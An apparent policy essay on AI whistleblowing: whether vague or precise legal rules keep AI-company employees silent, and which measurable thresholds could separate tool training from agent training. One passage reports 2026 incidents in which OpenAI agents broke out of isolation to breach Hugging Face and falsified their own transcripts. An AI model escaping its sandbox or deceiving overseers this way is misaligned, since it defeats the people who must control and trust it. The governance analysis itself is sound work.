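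Neither experiment shows that people believed their own excuses. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues came closer to showing this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). In each pair of students, one played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after being injured in a road accident, and the other played the driver. Both read the same evidence. Before negotiating, they privately guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

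When students learned their roles before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers' on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterward, the gap was only about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. Having a stake seems to have changed how they read the evidence. Of these experiments, this one best supports sincere rationalization, and it suggests that the engineer and an inspector could read the same training records and honestly disagree. It also suggests that a legislature should offer employees advice from people with no stake in the company, since employees know who pays them before they read the evidence.

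Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel compared vague and precise legal norms experimentally in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (2008). They argue that the vagueness of a legal norm affects how much room it leaves for self-interest and social norms. Social norms could matter a lot in an AI company. If every team lengthens its episodes each month and nobody objects, a new employee may take that as evidence that the practice is legal.

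All of this research concerns people's own choices, claims and judgments. It applies most directly to the engineer, who decides whether to start the run. The colleague also has a stake, through salary and shares. But the colleague could blame someone else for the run, and so may have less need for an excuse.

### When other people decide whether to speak up

Experiments on bystanders are more relevant to the colleague. Russell Clark and Larry Word, in *Why Don't Bystanders Help? Because of Ambiguity?* (1972), had students overhear a maintenance worker fall in the next room. When the worker cried out in pain, everyone helped, whether alone or in a group, but when students heard the same fall without the cries, they helped less than half the time. The students did not have to accuse anyone or risk their jobs, so the result is probably better evidence about noticing a problem than about reporting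 an employer.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, measured reporting in laboratory firms. A manager could break the law in a way that benefited the firm and harmed the public, and employees could blow the whistle. In some sessions, members of the public could express approval or disapproval of the employees' choices. Public judgment increased whistleblowing when the public knew more about the harm, but reduced it when the public knew less.

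The whistleblowers apparently cared whether others would see the harm they saw. This fits the case of the colleague who expects an authority to disagree. But the experiment did not directly test vague law, because it varied what onlookers knew about the harm, not the definition of the violation. In a direct test, employees would see the same misconduct under a vague rule and a precise one, and could report it at some loss to themselves. Researchers would then ask those who stayed silent whether they thought it was a violation.

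### Which virus experiments were "gain-of-function"?

A dispute over US-funded virus research shows that experts can disagree about whether a rule covers an experiment, even when they know what the scientists did. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air.

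The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health, was funding a non-profit called EcoHealth Alliance, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there put the spike proteins of newly discovered bat coronaviruses onto another bat coronavirus to learn whether the new ones could infect human cells. In 2016, NIAID staff asked whether this work fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not. NIAID agreed, but required EcoHealth to stop the experiments and tell the agency if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as much as the original.

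In a later experiment, one of the hybrids made mice with a human receptor sicker than the original virus did. Senator Rand Paul and some scientists, including the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, said the work was gain-of-function research because the researchers had combined viruses without knowing how dangerous the result would be, and one hybrid had proved more harmful. Anthony Fauci, then director of NIAID, replied that qualified staff had reviewed the work and concluded that it was not gain-of-function research. NIH also argued that the original viruses had not been shown to infect people and that nobody had expected the result in mice.

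The two sides were partly using different definitions. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan if the term is used in its generic sense, which covers a lot of ordinary, unregulated work. He distinguished this from the narrower category that the government regulates. Whether the research had anything to do with the origin of COVID-19 is a separate question. NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it.

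Each side can suspect the other of rationalizing, because funders and grantees had an interest in a narrow reading and political opponents had an interest in a broad one. We can't tell from the public arguments who was sincere, and both readings have some basis in how scientists use the term. A technician in a funded laboratory who thought the work broke the pause would have had good reason to doubt that the agency would agree, since it had already decided that the work did not.

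The case provides no evidence that vague wording kept anyone silent. NIAID staff raised the question in 2016, before the experiment in mice. Their task was easier than that of an employee who suspects a manager, because asking grantees such questions was part of their job. The tenfold condition did not prevent all disagreement either. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report the result in mice promptly, and EcoHealth said that it had reported it in 2018. Documents can help to settle that dispute, but they cannot settle which meaning of "gain-of-function" is correct.

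### What AI insiders are unsure about

AIWI, the non-profit behind *Third Opinion*, has asked people inside AI companies about their doubts. Its founder, Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Roughly half of the respondents had low confidence in their ability to assess risks. One, in Koch's paraphrase, found it hard to tell appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones and worried about turning minor issues into major crises.

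Koch did not say how many people had responded, and the survey was still open. He mentioned a campaign that AIWI had just launched. WIN (2025), an international whistleblowing network, dates the launch to July 30, 2025, so the figures are probably from that summer, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AIWI distributed the survey through its own network and a public call for responses, so people who were already worried may have been more likely to answer.

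The result is also about risk, and an employee can know what the law says but be unsure how dangerous a project is. A cap of 200 actions would help with this doubt, because the colleague could report a cap of 500 without judging how dangerous the project was. A ban on "general autonomous agents" would help less. A ban on systems that pose a serious danger would require the judgment that half of the respondents doubted they could make.

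Other answers suggest that a clear rule would not be enough. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concern or act on it. More than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers, and 55% did not know about the whistleblowing policy that their company claims to have.

A precise rule might make employees more confident that officials would understand a report, since an official can compare 500 with 200 without knowing much about reinforcement learning. But it would not make officials more likely to act. The fourth row of the table above shows that for an employee who expects nothing to happen after a violation is confirmed, reporting is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.78.

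### Two incidents under one definition

The EU's AI Act already has a vague reporting rule, which requires AI developers to tell the EU's AI Office about any "serious incident". The rule applies to companies, so their decisions are only indirect evidence about employees. But OpenAI had two incidents in 2026 that the definition of "serious incident" did not clearly cover, and it reported one of them.

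LawAI explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use. They later added rules for the models inside those products but did not adapt the definition. It covers incidents that lead to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
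- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports broad industry criticism that many of the terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission has drafted guidance on them, but according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the draft applies only to high-risk AI systems and does not address the separate duty for developers of advanced models.

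The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July bypassed measures meant to isolate them from the internet and each other, and some of them falsified their own transcripts. Few people would call this minor, but it is hard to fit into any of the four categories. Nobody was hurt, no physical property was damaged, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights.

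The Commission's non-binding guidelines on advanced models go further and include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model". It is unclear whether this phrase covers attacks by a model or only attacks on one. LawAI favors the broader reading, partly because the guidelines mention "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment.

It was also unclear whether the Act covered the models involved. The main one was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the Act mostly applies to models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but OpenAI released it on July 9, after the incident had begun. Even with a complete record of what the agents did, an employee would have needed to answer both legal questions to know whether the company had to report the incident.

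OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but not about the RubyGems incident in May. It has not said whether it reported a third incident, a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The definition was equally vague in May and July, so vagueness cannot by itself explain why OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not the RubyGems incident. The Hugging Face incident may simply have seemed more serious. Publicity could also explain it. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a critical commentary in Fortune, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. By then, a report to the regulator would have revealed little damaging information that wasn't already public, so the "cost of reporting" in the formula had fallen. The RubyGems incident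 became widely known only later, so reporting it in May would have revealed something OpenAI could still keep quiet.

The vague wording may still have had an effect. A company that would rather not report an incident can stay silent more comfortably if its lawyers can say, in good faith, that the duty does not apply. A clear duty to report any cyberattack by a model would have removed that argument. But a company can take weeks to get legal advice on a vague duty, while an employee may have to interpret it alone. Nothing public about either incident shows whether an employee wanted to report it and held back.

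In the United States, a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly, unless it involves something like a data breach or an effect on investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). An American employee may therefore stay silent about such behavior because no rule requires disclosure, rather than because the rule is vague.

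### Do fear and futility matter more?

Employees may also keep quiet about violations they recognize, because they fear for their jobs or think a report would achieve nothing. If this explains most silence, a precise rule would change little, because these employees already know they have seen a violation.

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers picked at random from lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% had "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning they understood its general nature and scope, though perhaps not every detail. The most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations. Beri and Baker also looked for what had discouraged these people before they reported.

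| What discouraged the whistleblower | Present | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 47% | 30% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43% | 40% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40% | 43% |
| Legal consequences for the whistleblower | 17% | 43% |
| Harm to the organization | 7% | 10% |

The "present" figures are minimums, because each factor may also have been present in many of the unclear cases. Fear of retaliation, for example, could have been a factor in 43% to 83% of cases. Employers retaliated against at least 57% of the whistleblowers, so the fear was often justified.

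Everyone in the sample eventually reported, so these numbers are only weak evidence that fear and futility matter more than vagueness. If people who are unsure tend to stay silent, a sample of people who spoke up will consist mostly of those who were sure, which is what Beri and Baker found. They would have found the same thing if insiders nearly always knew what was going on and uncertainty hardly mattered. Beri and Baker acknowledge that leaving out unreported wrongdoing is a limitation. They collected some information on colleagues who chose not to report, but it was too sparse and imprecise to release as separate data.

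The table also could not have shown that employees were commonly unsure whether the conduct was a violation, because none of its five categories covers that doubt. Some of it may be counted in the third row, since an employee who expects an authority to say "this isn't clearly illegal" might describe the worry as doubt that anyone would act.

Surveys of US federal employees avoid the first problem because they include people who stayed silent. In 1980, the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects federal employees from unfair treatment, began asking employees about wrongdoing they had seen. In its early surveys, those who had not reported it most often said they thought nothing would be done, and fewer mentioned fear of reprisal. This supports the view that expecting no action is a major reason employees stay silent. But much of what those employees saw was waste and theft,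 which are easier to recognize than the difference between a coding tool and an agent.

Recent interviews with engineers also support the rival explanation. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that AI and software engineers in several industries readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. They often knew which safeguards they wanted but had no authority to introduce them, and said raising concerns harmed them professionally. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". But the engineers were describing ethical problems, and someone who is sure a system is unfair may still be unsure whether it is illegal.

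*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers polled by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. These answers are weak evidence that vagueness is unimportant, because the question already assumed that professional risk was the reason for the silence. The concerns could also be about accuracy or capability, and keeping quiet in a meeting is very different from failing to report a crime.

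One respondent to AIWI's survey, quoted on its campaign page *AI Companies*, expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. According to a former insider, managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. At such a company, an employee might have to reveal their suspicion to find out what a vague rule meant.

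Whistleblowers who are right can still end up worse off. AIWI has published the cases of six named whistleblowers at technology and AI companies. One of them, Lukasz Krupski, raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but was still unemployed when AIWI described his case. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. For people with this much to lose, C can easily be larger than B, and then reporting would not be worthwhile under the formula, however clear the law was. Both men spoke up anyway, probably because they valued the result more than money.

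### The dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that this is itself a warning to everyone who still works there.

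In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", the Wall Street Journal reported. The three deny this and wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs".

Koch and his co-authors add details that favor the researchers. Korbak's roles had included dealing with an outside group that was evaluating the Hugging Face breach. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Koch and his co-authors campaign for whistleblowers or have worked at an AI company, and OpenAI has published no further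 evidence. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified.

The dispute also isn't clearly retaliation for whistleblowing, since none of the three is known to have been fired for reporting a violation of law. But colleagues who watched it may have concluded that talking to outsiders about safety is dangerous, whatever the company's reasons were. That would raise C for the next employee and support the view that fear keeps people silent.

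It also suggests that fear and vagueness are harder to separate than the rival explanation assumes. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what the researchers' jobs allowed them to share. An employee who sees someone fired in such a dispute may become afraid because the company's confidentiality rules are unclear. A law that listed exactly what an employee may tell an inspector would help with this, but a more precise ban on agent training would not.

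Fear can also make a vague ban more likely to silence employees. In the illustrative case, reporting is worthwhile when p, the probability that the authority would agree, exceeds 0.5. If the personal harm from reporting doubles from 30 to 60, p must exceed 0.71. A colleague who is 60% sure of agreement would report in the first case but stay silent in the second. This silence requires both fear and doubt, so a survey that asked for the single main reason would be misleading.

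Vague rules probably keep some employees silent, but the evidence that fear and a sense of futility do so is more direct, because whistleblowers and silent employees have described both in their own words. Vagueness likely has the most effect on people who would take a moderate risk and think they are probably right. It likely has little effect on those who expect to lose their careers or believe that no authority would act.

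AIWI is running a new survey with Coventry University that could help measure the size of each group. It is open to employees of six leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and covers barriers to speaking up and how people evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report. To distinguish the explanations, the researchers would need to ask people who stayed silent whether they thought they had seen a violation, whether they expected others to agree, and what they thought would happen to them if they spoke up. These questions would still miss anyone who had sincerely decided that nothing was wrong, because they would not remember having had a concern.

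## Can any measurable quantity mark the line?

A numerical limit in the law could remove an employee's doubt about whether a training run is illegal, but it would have to limit the right quantity. Anyone with a thermometer could check compliance with a ban on training in data centers warmer than 30°C, but temperature has nothing to do with agents. A good limit for a tool-only rule would use a quantity that staff can read from records the company already keeps and that rises as a system acts more independently. It would also be hard for a company to stay under the limit while training the kind of system that legislators want to prevent.

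| Quantity | Origin of the limit | Can staff read it from ordinary records? | Does it track agency? | How a company could comply but defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training FLOP | Published proposals | Partly; they need the whole run's total and a formula | No | Train on another model's transcripts |
| Number of episodes | Illustration | Yes | No, often the reverse | Use fewer, longer episodes |
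| Longest permitted episode | Illustration | Yes, in the settings | Roughly | Divide a long task into linked episodes |
| Kinds of outside software | Illustration | Yes, in the list of functions | Weakly | Rely on one very general program |
| Time between human approvals | Illustration | In product logs, not training records | Fairly well | Make approval a formality |

Several published proposals limit FLOP, including MIRI's draft treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two others. Bilge's would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory, and Miotti and Wasil's would do the same above 10^24. The other four limits in the table are illustrations. The proposal to regulate agents by their "autonomous action sequences" is close to a limit on episode length. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), companies that argue a model is not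 among the most advanced should describe its "expected tool use" and "expected context length" (how much text it can take into account at once), but the Commission sets no limit on either.

### Two runs with the same FLOP

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, called its active parameters. Researchers usually estimate that generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses these figures, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds them to get 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token of reinforcement learning.

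The company is considering two runs. Run A has 7.5 million episodes of 20,000 tokens, and run B has 1 million episodes of 150,000 tokens.

Run A: 7.5 million × 20,000 = 1.5 × 10^11 tokens

Run B: 1 million × 150,000 = 1.5 × 10^11 tokens

Either run: 1.5 × 10^11 tokens × 10^11 parameters × 8 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Runs A and B both exceed MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Run A might involve no actions, since the K2 Team let its model use up to 64,000 tokens on a single answer, while run B might consist of long, unsupervised repairs. If the company halved each run, both would be legal, and run B would still contain 500,000 long episodes.

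MIRI's draft uses FLOP as a rough guide to a model's overall ability and does not try to separate tools from agents, so FLOP's inability to do so is not a mistake in the draft. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what cloud companies could tell regulators, similarly proposes "compute accounting" to measure how large a customer's workload is, and treats identifying the kind of workload as a separate task.

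Employees could at least read much of the information they need. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took exact counts of generated tokens from its training logs. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) describes a training program that logs the estimated FLOP of each part of the work at every step and stops when the total reaches a budget. A company could show its staff such a running total.

### Which operations count?

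If the company counts only the 6 FLOP per parameter for training and ignores the 2 for generation, both runs total 9 × 10^22 FLOP and are legal. Some researchers would count more than 8 FLOP per parameter. During reinforcement learning, many developers compare the model with a frozen copy to limit how much it changes, which takes about 2 more FLOP per parameter for each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes this comparison in its count. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) adds another 2 for calculating how likely the model was to write each token before the latest update.

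| Operations counted | FLOP per parameter per token | Total for run A or B | Under a limit of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 6 | 9 × 10^22 | Legal |
| Training and generation | 8 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Illegal |
| These and the frozen copy | 10 | 1.5 × 10^23 | Illegal |
| All of these and the earlier likelihoods | 12 | 1.8 × 10^23 | Illegal |

The gap can be much larger, because these totals assume that the model trains on every token it generates. In the main experiment in *Divergent Paths*, generation took 89% of the FLOP and training 11%. One reason is that the researchers, like the K2 Team, discarded groups of attempts that all received the same score. If generation did not count, a company with the same split could use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit, and declare only 8.8 × 10^22.

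MIRI's draft is unclear about whether generating episodes for reinforcement learning counts as training. *Article II* defines a training run as any "computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play". Since reinforcement learning requires episodes to learn from, the most natural reading is that generating them counts. But neither this definition nor the definition of FLOP mentions generating data, although the article lists "data generation" among the methods for creating frontier models. A company that recorded its episodes in March and trained on them in May could argue that only the work in May optimized the model's parameters.

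The European Commission's guidelines are clearer. They count the computation a developer uses to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data it throws away. Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the answers. They may also estimate the total, within a 30% margin of error. If a ban at 10^23 FLOP allowed the same margin, a company could honestly report 9 × 10^22 for a run that used 1.17 × 10^23.

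Even the definition of one operation varies. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever numerical format the chips use. MIRI's treaty would convert them to a standard 16-bit format if that gave a higher total, so a run in a more precise format could have a higher count under the treaty than under the Commission's method.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project. They are especially worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. According to them, the Commission's draft guidelines supported counting a teacher's training. The July 2025 guidelines let developers leave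 it out.

Distillation matters a lot for a tool-only rule because a model can learn agentic behavior from relatively few examples. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on the K2 Team's 132 million tokens of delegation transcripts would take about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of MIRI's limit, though those transcripts alone might not have been enough.

Generating training examples can also take more computation than training on them. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) describes using a model with 70 billion parameters to generate examples for one with 8 billion. By the usual estimate, generating each token takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP and training the smaller model on it takes 4.8 × 10^10. Counting only the smaller model's training would miss about three-quarters of the total, even leaving out the computation used to train the larger model.

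The usual estimate also leaves out the computation a model uses to process the episode so far before writing each token, which increases as the episode gets longer. Run B would therefore use somewhat more FLOP than run A, but the company could offset the difference by running fewer episodes. The estimate also omits the outside software and any models that judge the answers. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a project in which a separate, frozen model wrote 1,024 answers to each problem and a judge assessed every one. These two jobs took roughly 94% of the time in a typical training step, while updating the model being trained took about 10 seconds out of 413.

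There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article published by LawAI. But an authority could require every company to use the same formula. Employees would then know whether runs A and B were over the limit, even if the formula was somewhat arbitrary. They still could not tell from the compute total which run contained the long tasks.

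### The number of episodes

A limit on the number of episodes would be easy to check. An employee could multiply the number of problems by the number of attempts at each, both of which are ordinary settings. But run A has 7.5 times as many episodes as run B, so a limit of 5 million would forbid run A's short tasks and permit run B's long ones. It would also encourage companies to make episodes longer to get more training out of each.

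The number of episodes is more useful alongside the number of tokens. Dividing tokens by episodes gives an average episode length of 20,000 tokens in run A and 150,000 in run B. However, a company could lower the average by adding many short episodes, so a regulator would learn more from the length of the longest episode.

### The longest permitted episode

Of the quantities a company sets during training, the maximum length of an episode probably tracks agency best. This is the setting the engineer raised from 50 actions to 500. Anyone with access to the configuration file can read it, and a threshold of 200 actions would separate the bug fixer from the overnight maintainer.

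Episode length is still a rough guide, because a model that keeps failing also needs more actions. Longer training episodes don't necessarily make a model more dangerous either, since a model that practices breaking into computers in 30 actions may be more dangerous than one that practices fixing bugs in 500. Experiments with puzzles and linked math problems also suggest that training on shorter tasks can improve performance on longer ones, so a limit on episode length would not strictly limit what the model can do afterwards.

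Legislators would have to choose a unit. If they limited hours, a company with chips that run the model twice as fast could fit about twice as much work into the same time, while a slow test suite could use up an hour in which the model did nothing. If they limited actions, a company could let the model do more with each one, since a single command can rename one file or start a program that rewrites a thousand. Defining an action as one call to outside software would make actions easy to count but would not limit how much each call does.

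A company could also get around the limit by linking several short episodes, or by having the model start copies of itself that each stay under it. The law could count linked episodes as one and add the copies' actions to those of the model that started them. Staff would then need to know where an episode's starting files came from and what the copies did. Engineers who built the training data would probably know this, but a colleague who saw only the configuration file would not.

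### Kinds of outside software

A rule could instead list the software that a model may operate. It might permit a search engine and a calculator but forbid email and online banking. Training code has to define each function that the model can call, so an engineer could compare those functions with the rule's list.

One program can support very different tasks. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* uses two sets of website tasks. In one, the model works on a single page, for example to select a date. In the other, it fills in forms and places orders across several pages of a company's software. A rule that permitted or forbade browsers would treat both sets alike.

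A code runner is even more general, because a model that can write and run programs can do much of what other software does. If the law permitted code runners, the rest of the list would matter less, but forbidding them would also forbid the bug fixer and many ordinary coding assistants.

Legislators could instead limit the model's permissions to reach the internet, spend money or change files outside its test environment. Staff could check these permissions too, and the permissions are closer to what makes an independent system dangerous. But a model can practice placing orders in a simulated shop without any of them. The rule would therefore have to cover realistic simulations, and someone would have to decide how realistic a simulation must be to count.

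California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, treated giving a model access to tools as a modification made after training, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The bill is a useful precedent for regulating software that a company adds later, but it did not distinguish permitted tools from forbidden ones.

### Time between human approvals

A person using a tool decides each next step, so the time a system works between approvals is close to a direct measure of agency. A product that needs approval before every edit is more like a tool than one that needs it once a day. Product engineers could find this interval in settings or logs.

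The number would be less useful for judging training, where people do not normally approve individual steps. Spending one minute approving each episode in run A would take 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work for one person, even if every episode were a single answer to a programming problem. A limit on approval intervals would therefore have to apply to products. By the time a company released a product, it would already have trained the system that supporters of a tool-only rule want to prevent.

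Time is also a poor unit for fast systems. A model that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in half an hour. Counting actions between approvals would solve this, but a company could present hundreds of changes at once with a button that approves them all, and most users might press it without reading. The law could require "meaningful" approval, but then an employee would have to judge whether the user had really considered the changes, and the rule would no longer be a bright line.

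### How limits age

A fixed FLOP limit becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. If post-training became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI cites for training in general, the company could get the results of run B with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP a year later, well under the limit. Reinforcement learning may improve at a different rate, though.

Progress can also be sudden. MIRI's *International Agreement* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computing about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator that lowered its limit a little each year could fall behind after one such discovery. A commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100 chip, would be enough to train a superintelligence, and argued that a limit that low would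 be impractical to enforce, so no plan should depend on one.

Meanwhile, chips become cheaper and companies spend more, so more models cross the line. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and predicted that more developers would reach such thresholds as prices fell. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. An authority could therefore receive more and more reports about models that are no longer unusual, while models trained more efficiently stay below the line and go unreported.

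Limits on episode length can also become outdated. If next year's models can do in 150 actions what now takes 500, a limit of 200 will no longer prevent that work. A limit on permissions may last longer, because sending money is the same act however efficiently a developer trained the model.

### What SB 53 leaves unreported

California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents only if they involve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For smaller models, the statute only encourages reports, according to AGORA's copy. The operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but run A or run B would add only about 0.1% of the threshold. A company could therefore turn a smaller model into an agent without bringing it noticeably closer to the threshold.

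LawAI points out that public data do not show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it wasn't, the law would not have required a report about that model's conduct, even if the incident had met every other part of the definition. Even an OpenAI employee who knew exactly what the agents did might have needed the model's training total to tell whether the company had to report the incident.

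The legislature knew that the threshold would leave gaps. It wrote in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* generally supports the law's limited scope but warns that the fixed threshold could gradually stop matching the abilities it was meant to capture.

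### Can better drafting fix these problems?

Supporters of measurable limits can reply that a limit need not be permanent. MIRI's draft agreement would let the head of its technical body change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP when technological developments require it. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing standards as often as every three or six months.

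Frequent changes would make a limit harder to remember, but employees could keep track if the authority published each number with the date it took effect. The law would also have to specify whether a new limit applied to runs already underway. Changing the limit helps when it becomes outdated, but not when the law measures the wrong thing. For example, a lower FLOP limit would still treat runs A and B alike.

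The threshold could also move automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecasts that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That might suit a reporting duty, because the authority's workload would stay manageable. But companies often keep their training totals secret, so an employee might not know the size of the largest run. And if the rule were a ban, the permitted amount would grow whenever someone trained a larger model.

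Legislators could also combine quantities. Suppose a rule forbade post-training that used more than 10^23 FLOP *and* included episodes of more than 100,000 tokens. It would permit run A and forbid run B, as supporters of a tool-only rule would probably want. But the company could make run B legal by reducing it to 800,000 episodes, which would use 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the rule forbade runs that exceeded *either* limit, the shorter run B would remain illegal, but so would run A. Casper and colleagues prefer separate triggers for cost and computing because two limits are harder to evade when exceeding either one is enough, but a ban on agents that worked this way would also forbid more tools.

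Numbers could also be useful without marking the boundary between tools and agents. A legislature could require developers to declare them to an authority and make an undeclared or excessive amount a violation. The company might declare a maximum of 50 actions, a code runner with no internet access and 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The authority would still have to decide whether the run was acceptable, but employees would not. If the company had to show staff the declaration, anyone who later saw a cap of 500 actions could report the discrepancy. The EU already requires companies to report their estimated FLOP to two significant figures when a model reaches the threshold. Casper and colleagues would require an itemized report that explains each calculation and exemption. These requirements cover computing or cost, but a similar form could include episode length and software.

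LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general models. This would narrow the gap in SB 53 by attaching the duty to the developer instead of the model, so employees would no longer need to know the total training compute of the model involved. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat which companies to cover as one of the important choices California faces in carrying out the law, which has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

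Limiting a rule to frontier developers works better for incident reports than it would for a ban on training agents. At MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, run A or run B would cost roughly $120,000. Many companies that have never trained a frontier model could afford that, and could start from a model someone else had released for free. Such a ban would not apply to them.

The last reply is to add a catch-all for cases that the numerical thresholds don't cover, as LawAI would do for incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly recommends using a threshold to decide which models need further scrutiny, not to measure danger. The EU's rules work roughly this way. The Commission presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, but the company can argue that it is not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if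 it has equivalent abilities or impact.

A tool-only rule could presume that episodes of more than 200 actions are agent training, let companies argue otherwise, and let the authority designate shorter training as agent training. An employee who saw the company raise its cap on actions per episode to 500 could then report a clear fact without deciding what an agent is. If the company kept the cap at 200 but linked three episodes, the employee would have to rely on the catch-all for shorter training and make much the same judgment as under a broad ban.

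## Is a report about a number easier to believe?

An official who receives an employee's report has to decide whether to investigate before knowing whether the report is true. Suppose the law bans training autonomous agents and also sets MIRI's limits, so developers must report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance and may not use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Two employees of the same company write to the authority. One reports, "They are training an autonomous agent." The other reports, "Run 14 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP and was not declared."

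### What an investigator could check

| | "They are training an autonomous agent" | "Run 14 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP and was not declared" |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Ask which project the employee means and what they saw | Look for run 14 among the company's declarations |
| Company records | Training tasks, settings, product plans, interviews with staff | Job records for the chips, token counts, the logged FLOP total |
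| Outside records | Few, perhaps advertisements or contracts with customers | Cloud bills, electricity use, chip purchases |
| Innocent explanation | The model is a coding tool that needs long episodes to finish its tests | The company declared the run under another name, counted FLOP differently or had an exemption |
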